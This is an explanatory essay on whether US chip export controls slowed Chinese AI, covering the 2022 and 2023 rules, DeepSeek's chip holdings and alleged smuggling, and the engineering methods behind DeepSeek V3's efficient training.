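# What DeepSeek's efficient models show about chip controls as a brake on Chinese AI

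## How US chip controls were meant to slow Chinese AI

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and at first officials reviewed most applications with a presumption of refusal. Developers of large AI models need thousands of these chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, works under these controls. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, judged both models broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time for V3, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Nvidia soon lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, and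 many people concluded that the controls had failed.

Whether they had failed depends on what they could have done in the first place, and that question needs some vocabulary.

### What AI chips do, and how developers count the work

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once. Most are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the design began in video-game hardware. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which the chip multiplies by numbers that represent the text being processed. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a FLOP. Compute is the computing power available to a developer.

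A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it can process data, read its own memory, and exchange data with other chips over links called the interconnect. Interconnect speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Hundreds or thousands of chips share the work and exchange partial results throughout, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data from other chips.

A training run sets a model's parameters. It begins with pre-training, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and a program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model reasons and behaves. Developers show it good answers, or let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. In inference, the finished model answers users. Khan,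 Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, point out that processing speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference.

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameter costs about twice as much again. So:

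training FLOP ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. The rule counts only activated parameters because some models, including DeepSeek's, use only part of their parameters for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion, so the rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the figure at about 250 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, the rule gives 2,430 billion and the paper gives 2,448 billion. The rule is rough but good enough to compare training runs.

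Developers often count in GPU-hours instead, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into GPU-hours by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour. The H800, the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But chips are idle much of the time, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves only 15 to 35 per cent of that maximum. At 25 per cent, the example run above takes about 67,000 GPU-hours and costs about $135,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would finish the example run in about 33 hours. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster.

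### The October 2022 rule and the gap in it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau gave mostly military reasons for it. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons (including nuclear weapons), and to surveil its citizens.

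A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed. The bureau calculated processing power by multiplying the number of bits in each operation by the trillions of operations per second, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip reaches that with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or with 600 trillion at 8 bits. To reach the interconnect threshold, a chip had to be able to exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

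Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the H100, was well over both limits. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had slower links between chips.

| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing at 16 bits | 989 trillion FLOP a second | 989 trillion FLOP a second |
| Score on the 2022 processing test (limit 4,800) | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Links between chips in a server (2022 limit 600 GB/s) | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
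| Licence for China under the 2022 rule | needed | not needed |
| Licence for China under the 2023 rule | needed | needed |

So the H800 had more than three times the processing power at which the rule began to apply, but was still legal to sell. Nvidia also cut its performance on 64-bit numbers, but AI training uses shorter ones. The restriction that affected training was the slower link between chips, which according to Zhao and colleagues applied inside a server, where eight chips sit together. For traffic between servers, DeepSeek gave each chip its own network card. The slower links made training harder, but good engineers could design around them.

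The drafters left this opening because they did not know that Nvidia can alter chips after manufacture. Government sources told CSIS that officials had thought a new chip built to pass one of the two tests would take Nvidia several years, and had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It slowed the links of the older A100 by blowing some of these fuses and sold the result as the A800. The H800 took a little more re-engineering. Former officials said the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until the following October.

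The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800s and H800s that went to China before the ban. It also cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in this period, because the legal chips were close enough to the originals. The control cannot have hindered buyers much if they had so little reason to evade it.

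The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a revision on 17 October 2023, and its chip rule took effect a month later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau acknowledged that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision dropped the interconnect test, so a data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on processing power alone. This change immediately covered the H800.

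The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one forbidden chip with several smaller ones. The rule required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of 5.92 or more. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 is below the limit on processing score, but three of them together exceed it. If each measures 300 square millimetres, its density is about 6.7, so it would need a licence. Sellers of chips somewhat below these thresholds had to notify the bureau, which could then require a licence.

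Nvidia responded with another scaled-down chip, the H20. It has far less processing power than the H800, but Khan and colleagues rate it as highly competitive for some inference work, where memory speed matters more. The controls therefore limited training more than running models for users, until Washington restricted the H20 too in 2025.

### How a shortage of chips hurts a lab

The most obvious way chip controls hurt a lab is by limiting its final training run, the one that produces the released model. With fewer chips, the lab must train a smaller model, use less text, or wait longer. For example, the network DeepSeek designed for V3 could in theory have connected up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

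A chip shortage also limits experiments, which take up more compute than the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The error bars are wide, and the figures measure money rather than FLOP, but most of the spending at all three went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. DeepSeek also runs trials. Before it trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise, it tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters to see how much accuracy it would lose.

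More chips therefore let a lab make more attempts at finding a better method. The research organisation RAND, in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), considered this a significant edge for American companies. A lab that is behind can save some of the cost by copying what has worked elsewhere, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two reasons to doubt that copying closes the gap. First, even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the rival would move on in that time. Second, MiniMax and Z.ai, which are well placed to copy, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

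The remaining harm is to inference. A lab with an excellent model can have too few chips to serve everyone who wants it, and so have to ration access, answer slowly or charge more. The share of compute used for inference varies between companies. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, from January 2025, puts the typical share at 60 to 80 per cent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, spent about $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, which makes inference about 40 per cent. Even 40 per cent is a large share of a limited stock of chips. Training also depends on inference, because a model has to write out many attempts at a problem before developers can reward the good ones.

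These harms may not all occur at the same time. A single training run is the hardest thing for chip controls to stop, because a lab can pause its other work for two months and use all its chips for the run. Khan and colleagues found that recent generations of chips had stayed in use for training leading models for about four years, and expected the generation that includes the H800 to remain useful throughout 2026. Chips bought in 2023 could therefore support models released long after sales had stopped. This is the main reason CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to flaws in the 2022 rule rather than to a general weakness of chip controls.

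A chip shortage limits inference later, once a model is good enough to attract many users. The effect of missed experiments takes even longer to appear, because they would have improved models the lab has yet to build. Meanwhile, the leading labs' training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI trend estimates quoted by CSIS, better methods made a given amount of compute about 3 times as effective each year, while the compute itself grew by about 4.6 times. If two labs start with equal compute and share the same methods, but one has a fixed stock of chips and the other grows at the trend rate, the second will have 4.6 times as much compute after one year and about 21 times as much after two. No Chinese lab was ever quite this constrained, because some chips were always on sale, but the calculation shows how a shortage can be mild in the year a rule is introduced and severe two years later.

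### What would count as a brake

Official statements of how far behind the controls should keep Chinese AI are hard to find. CSIS describes the strategy as pushing China back as far as possible while the United States extends its lead in compute. It complains that, without a definition of success, analysts alternate between hailing and vilifying the controls. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found the goal no clearer after Washington opened a path for sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in January 2026. The aim could be to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it develops.

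Slowing is the aim that DeepSeek's models seemed to refute, and it can have a definite meaning. The lag is the number of months between a US model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. The controls act as a brake if they make that lag longer than it would otherwise have been:

brake = lag with the controls − lag without them

Suppose a Chinese lab matches a US model after eight months. If it would have needed five months with free access to chips, the controls delayed it by three, but if it would have needed eight anyway, they had no effect. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) includes an argument that the controls may even have shortened the lag, because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods.

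All three cases start from the same eight-month lag, and only that lag can be measured. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed in 2023 and 2024 with the H100 on free sale in China. Comparing the years before and after the rule doesn't help much, because the controls kept changing and because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the rule, in late 2022, and set off a surge of AI spending that would have changed the lag anyway. A short lag is therefore compatible with controls that slowed Chinese labs a lot, if those labs would otherwise have caught up or gone ahead, and a long lag is compatible with controls that had no effect. The available evidence is less direct and consists of how many chips the labs had, what they gave up because they didn't have more, and whether the lag changed as the rules tightened and loosened.

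## Which chips DeepSeek had, and how it got them

DeepSeek's first large stock of chips came from its owner, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer had bought Nvidia chips for years before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. According to CSIS, Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told a Chinese interviewer that the fund had 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

### High-Flyer's clusters

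High-Flyer's second cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, had 10,000 A100s, the most advanced AI chips on sale at the time. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, dates its construction to 2021. That was a year before the first US rule, so High-Flyer needed no licence. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that the fund had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million, on two data centres by mid-2022. The only other companies in China with as many of these chips were four large technology firms.

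High-Flyer kept the cluster cheap by choosing a version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot and, at first, leaving out fast direct links between the chips. Each server had eight chips and one network card, compared with nine network cards in Nvidia's own A100 server. An and colleagues measured about 83 per cent of the Nvidia server's processing speed at 60 per cent of the price. That was enough for the fairly small models common in 2021. Later, for language models, the engineers linked the chips in pairs and wrote software that kept them calculating while data was in transit.

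So these engineers were already working around slow connections to save money before any export rule gave them another reason to. At least for this lab, that weakens the argument that Chinese engineers learned to be efficient because the controls made chips scarce.

High-Flyer turned its AI research into a separate company, DeepSeek, in May 2023. The fund put in at least $420 million and opened the A100 cluster to the new lab, according to a US House report that CyberScoop summarised. The two companies still share chips, and High-Flyer uses some for trading, so it is hard to say how many are DeepSeek's.

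### What DeepSeek has stated

High-Flyer also bought H800s while they were legal. University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) dates these purchases to before October 2023 but says the number bought is unknown. DeepSeek needed the newer chips for V3 because it trained the model using 8-bit numbers, which the A100 has no circuits for. The paper notes this limitation but also says that V3 ran mainly on A100s, which must be a mistake.

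DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It named no hardware in its first paper on R1, in January 2025. That September, in a supplement to the version published in *Nature*, it disclosed that it had used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model and had then trained R1 on 512 H800s. An and colleagues, writing as DeepSeek staff, had described the company's 10,000 A100s a year earlier, although a Reuters story carried by CTV News called the supplement the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning any.

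Both H800 figures are for particular training runs. A lab can own many more chips than it uses for one run, and most of its compute goes to other work. The 2,048 figure is therefore a minimum for DeepSeek's stock, though many readers in January 2025 took it for the total.

### The estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 chips

The best-known estimate of the total comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In late January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Adding the 10,000 older A100s brings the count to 60,000, which is why both numbers circulate.

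| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Sale to China without a licence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2022 | DeepSeek's engineers describe all 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 | DeepSeek reports using 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal | An unnamed US official's claim |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal until April 2025 | Nvidia made over a million for China |

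CSIS says this count comes from anonymous industry sources. Patel and colleagues introduce their main figures with "we believe" and refer readers to a separate product for the detailed analysis. They also mention H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived when they wrote. DeepSeek's own publications account for 12,048 of the 60,000 chips, about a fifth.

The rest is still plausible. CSIS has no precise figures but describes sales of A800s and H800s to China as enormous while they were legal. It would therefore not be surprising if a company that already had 10,000 A100s also had 10,000 H800s. The 30,000 H20s would be at most 3 per cent of the H20s Nvidia had made in the previous nine months. Patel and colleagues also mention DeepSeek job advertisements that promised access to tens of thousands of chips. The Virginia researchers, however, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper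 chips unsubstantiated.

Even if the total is right, it overstates what DeepSeek could use for training. Half of the estimated 60,000 chips are H20s, which suit inference better than training, and only 20,000 are the faster H800s and H100s. The disputed H100s are a sixth of the total but half of the chips best suited to training. V3's final run used about a fifth of the estimated H800s and no H100s. Extra H100s would have helped more with the experiments before that run.

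### The claims about H100s

Nvidia has never been able to sell the H100 legally in China, and CSIS notes that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not legally buy it either. If DeepSeek had H100s, it had good reason to hide them, so its own statements are not enough to establish whether it did.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the US data company Scale AI, made the largest claim when he told CNBC in early 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The German technology site heise online suggested in *DeepSeek* that this was a misunderstanding, since SemiAnalysis also counted 50,000 chips, but for all Hopper types together. Patel and colleagues warned against the same confusion. CSIS also mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but these contradict what the company later published in *Nature*.

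In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced findings that DeepSeek had reportedly relied on more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and may have evaded US rules to get them. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) attributes the number to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's breakdown includes only 10,000 chips that DeepSeek could not have bought legally, but the committee's wording casts doubt on all 60,000. Nine days later the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), dropped the "may" and said the report had revealed illicit diversion of chips through shell companies and other vendors.

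The committee also pointed to Singapore's arrest of three people who had allegedly sold advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). The arrests are a more concrete lead than an anonymous estimate, but they do not establish that the chips reached DeepSeek. The committee asked Nvidia for details of customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

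In June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls (Taipei Times, 2025). The official declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

Nvidia's internal records, which the committee later obtained, support the same conclusion. In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted them as putting V3's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had published exactly the same figure, so Nvidia's staff may simply have copied it. The committee's main complaint about V3 in the letter was that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek use H800s so efficiently.

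### What outsiders can check

Two days after the House report, University of Virginia researchers published a more cautious assessment, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), which found "no technical evidence" that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods would achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware.

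This shows that DeepSeek's account is possible but doesn't prove it. A trained model is a file of numbers, and training on different chips can produce equally good models. The researchers judged that a proper test would be slow and expensive, because they would have to buy H800s, rewrite DeepSeek's low-level software and measure its speed. They suggested that investigators look at a company's electricity use, materials and staffing instead.

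V3's design also suggests which chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek trained the model without splitting each layer across several chips, a common method that requires the chips to exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice to the H800's slow links. Engineers using H100s would have had less reason to avoid the method. CSIS considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, but not that it had only H800s.

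By late 2026, researchers could learn more from a finished model than the Virginia researchers had expected. In November, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of models' public parameters. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the pattern depends partly on how many cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the pattern, and DePue searched for the chip layout and starting value that best reproduced them. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

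The method pointed to Hopper chips for V3, which fits DeepSeek's account. But the H800 and H100 leave the same pattern, so the method cannot show whether DeepSeek used the legal H800 or the banned H100. DePue also estimated from the size of V3's training run that it would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 chips two to three months. That is close to the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported, although the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

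### The reports of smuggled Blackwells

Later allegations concern Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Six unnamed people said buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, then dismantled the servers and shipped the parts to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that server companies inspected the sites before the servers were dismantled. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "far-fetched", Gizmodo reported.

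A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters in February 2026, in a story carried by Arab News. The official said DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

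DePue's analysis matched both versions of V4, the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, to Blackwell chips, so if DeepSeek tried to remove traces of the chips it used, it missed some. This is much better evidence than the anonymous accounts, but it supports only part of the allegation. The traces show which kind of chip set the model's starting values and make it likely that the same kind did the training, but they do not show where the chips were. The State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek was also seeking remote access to data centres in Southeast Asia, and a model trained there could carry the same traces. The claim that the chips were in China still depends on unnamed sources.

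Nvidia's general denials have since become harder to sustain. According to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath at a closed hearing on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China through diversion. Serrano (2026), who reports this account in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*, adds that Huang seems to have given few details. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

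### What the chips' origins mean for the controls

The A100s are the weakest evidence against the controls, because export rules can't take back chips a buyer already owns. DeepSeek started with them, but by the time of V3 they were useful mainly for smaller experiments.

The H800s matter most because the technical evidence for V3 is consistent with them and DeepSeek says it used them for R1 too. High-Flyer could buy them legally because of a gap in the 2022 rule. V3 appeared 14 months after Washington closed that gap, but it ran on a type of chip sold before then, so its success counts against the 2022 rule and is little evidence about the 2023 one. The H20s came through a smaller gap in the 2023 rule.

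Smuggling would be a failure of enforcement, but also a sign that the controls were constraining Chinese labs. A lab has little reason to have servers taken apart abroad and shipped home in pieces if it can buy enough good chips openly. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that the reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. The extent to which smuggling weakens the controls depends on how many chips get through. Several thousand could support a large training run without meeting a lab's other needs.

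Two popular conclusions from early 2025 also conflict with each other. One was that DeepSeek had a huge hidden stock of H100s, and the other was that it had shown advanced chips to be unnecessary. The larger the hidden stock, the weaker the evidence from V3 that a lab can do without advanced chips. If DeepSeek had only H800s, its efficiency was impressive, but those chips still had the full processing power of the H100.

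## How DeepSeek V3 was trained on fewer chip-hours

A lab can cut the GPU-hours in a training run by doing fewer operations or by getting more operations per second from each chip. DeepSeek published enough figures on V3 to separate the two effects. V3's advantage over the model people usually compare it with comes almost entirely from doing fewer operations.

### How much work the run took

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. Most of the rest went on extending the length of text the model can handle. With 37 billion activated parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

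6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.664 million chip-hours equal about 9.6 billion seconds, so each H800 averaged about 343 trillion FLOP a second, or 35 per cent of its 16-bit maximum.

The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues give a fuller count of 250 billion FLOP per token, which raises the average to about 386 trillion FLOP a second per chip. They measured 385 trillion on the cluster. They also report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove them, but anyone who made them up would have had to keep them consistent across two papers published five months apart.

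DeepSeek V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Tony (2025), in *Inside DeepSeek-V3*, an issue of the newsletter Recode China AI, noted that Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as V3 and that V3 beat it on benchmarks. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of the training run, and Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists the GPU-hours.

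| | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.6 |
| Average FLOP a second per chip | 343 trillion | 342 trillion | 1.0 |

On this count DeepSeek's chips worked no faster than Meta's, and V3 took fewer GPU-hours because it needed fewer operations. The data are too rough to show that the speeds match so closely. Meta's 30.84 million hours may include work besides pre-training, and its 16,000 chips lost time to hardware faults. While running, each did 380 to 430 trillion FLOP a second. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is 385 or 432 trillion, depending on how attention is counted. Even the fuller count of V3's operations puts DeepSeek's chips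 only about 12 per cent ahead of Meta's average, and V3 still needed only about a tenth as many operations as Meta's model.

V3 also did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, while Meta used 16-bit ones. This gave DeepSeek's chips a higher peak speed, an advantage the table does not show. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP a second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit peak, and the H800 has the same processing power. V3 achieved only about 17 per cent of that 8-bit peak. Its design saved many operations but was harder to run efficiently, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into making up for that.

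The comparison with Llama also makes DeepSeek V3 look especially efficient. Meta chose a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, because it expected training to be more stable. Some of the elevenfold difference therefore comes from Meta's cautious choice of design.

### Using a twentieth of the model for each token

In a dense model, most parameters are in blocks that process each token separately after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. V3 has 61 layers, and each one after the first three has 256 experts to choose from, plus one that every token uses.

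At each of these layers, a small component called the router compares the numbers representing the token with a stored set of numbers for each expert, which gives 256 scores. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. These eight and the shared expert process the token, and the layer adds up the results, giving more weight to chosen experts with higher scores. Any specialities the experts have develop during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

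V3 activates 5.5 per cent of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 18 times as much computation to train on each token. But it would probably also be better than V3, so 18 overstates the saving. Measuring the saving fairly would require training a dense model on the same text to the same quality, and DeepSeek had no reason to do that.

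If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the error that training is meant to reduce, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable offset, which is added to its score when the router picks experts. After every training step, the software lowered the offset of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raised the offset of each underused one. The original scores, without the offsets, still decided how much each chosen expert's result counted. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalances.

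DeepSeek had already used a mixture of experts in V2, its model of May 2024, which activated 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. The idea is older and came from companies with plenty of chips. Google's GLaM, for example, had 1.2 trillion parameters, activated about 97 billion of them for each token, and took a third of the energy to train that OpenAI's GPT-3 had needed.

### A smaller memory for each conversation

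V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, a method carried over from V2. When a model writes an answer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones. The chip stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token at every layer so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. This store grows with the conversation, and reading it back often limits how fast the model can answer.

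V3's attention has 128 parallel parts, called heads, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. Storing everything would take 32,768 numbers per token at each layer. V3 instead compresses them into 512 numbers, from which it can work out approximate keys and values when needed, and stores 64 more that record the token's position. At two bytes per number and 61 layers:

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

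Llama saves memory in a simpler way, by letting groups of heads share keys and values. It needs about 516,000 bytes per token, seven times as much as V3. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up about 9 gigabytes in V3 and about 66 in Llama, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

This method saves mostly during inference, when the model writes text token by token. In pre-training the model already has the whole text, so the method does little to explain why that stage took only 2.664 million GPU-hours. It matters more for serving users and for the later training stage that produced R1.

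### Training with 8-bit numbers

A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory and half the time to send. But they are less accurate. In V3's format, one bit holds the sign, four set the scale and three hold the digits, so there are only eight possible values from 1 up to but not including 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on).

Software normally fits numbers into such a format by multiplying a whole table of them by one scaling factor, chosen so that the largest just fits. If one value is extreme, this scaling pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek used many more scaling factors, one for every 128 numbers in the data flowing through the model and one for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so that an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group.

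The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, keeping only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. The engineers therefore had the chip move the total to a more precise part of the processor after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive components, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials before V3, each on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of 16-bit training.

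None of this has to do with the export rules. The whole Hopper generation, including the H100, has the same imprecise addition, and Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time. Tony cites a 2023 Microsoft paper that reported a 75 per cent gain in speed from it. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 was the first large openly released model trained this way.

### Hiding the traffic between chips

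A mixture of experts reduces calculation but adds communication between chips. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results sent back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this communication takes about as long as the calculation. If one had to finish before the other started, the chips would be idle for about half the run.

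DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule called DualPipe. It builds on the pipeline, a common arrangement in which different chips hold successive groups of layers. V3's pipeline had 16 stages. Small batches of text pass forward through the stages to produce predictions, and then the corrections pass backward. Chips at one end sit idle while a batch is at the other, so DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends at once. It also pairs a batch going forward with one going backward on the same chip, so that the chip calculates for one while the other's data are in transit.

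The schedule needs some extra memory because each chip holds parameters for two stages. Zhao and colleagues timed a training step at 19.9 seconds, and the chips spent about 2.1 seconds of that, roughly a tenth, waiting in the pipeline. But the schedule overlapped nearly all the traffic to and from the experts with computation.

The engineers also reduced network traffic. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, requiring eight trips over the network. DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four servers. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. This at least halves the network traffic in the worst case. Custom code written in low-level instructions for Nvidia chips manages the traffic, but it occupies 20 of the 132 processor cores on every H800, or 15 per cent.

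DeepSeek also trained V2 on H800s, so comparing it with V3 shows roughly how much the chip-level work helped. V2 took 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and V3 took 180,000, only 4 per cent more, although V3 does 61 per cent more operations per token. Each chip therefore did about 55 per cent more useful work an hour. Tony quotes a researcher's estimate of 60 per cent, based on activated parameters. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the gain came from 8-bit numbers and how much from the better schedule.

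### Whether the controls caused the efficiency

Tony wrote that hardware restrictions had forced labs like DeepSeek to innovate. University of Virginia researchers warned that export controls can push a rival to innovate in ways that erode the American lead. One way to test this is to sort DeepSeek's methods by whether they make up for the H800's slow links or would have been useful on any chip.

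| Method | What it saves | Use on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | Just as useful |
| Latent attention | Memory for each conversation | Just as useful |
| 8-bit numbers | Time per multiplication, memory, traffic | Just as useful |
| DualPipe | Waiting for data and for other stages | Useful |
| Limit of four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Useful, though the best limit might differ |
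| Not splitting layers across chips | Traffic inside each server | Less reason to do it |

Only the last method is clearly a response to the export rule, which left DeepSeek with the H800's slower links. Meta, whose H100 chips had faster links, split each layer across the eight chips of a server. DeepSeek did not, so it had to fit the model into memory by other means, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

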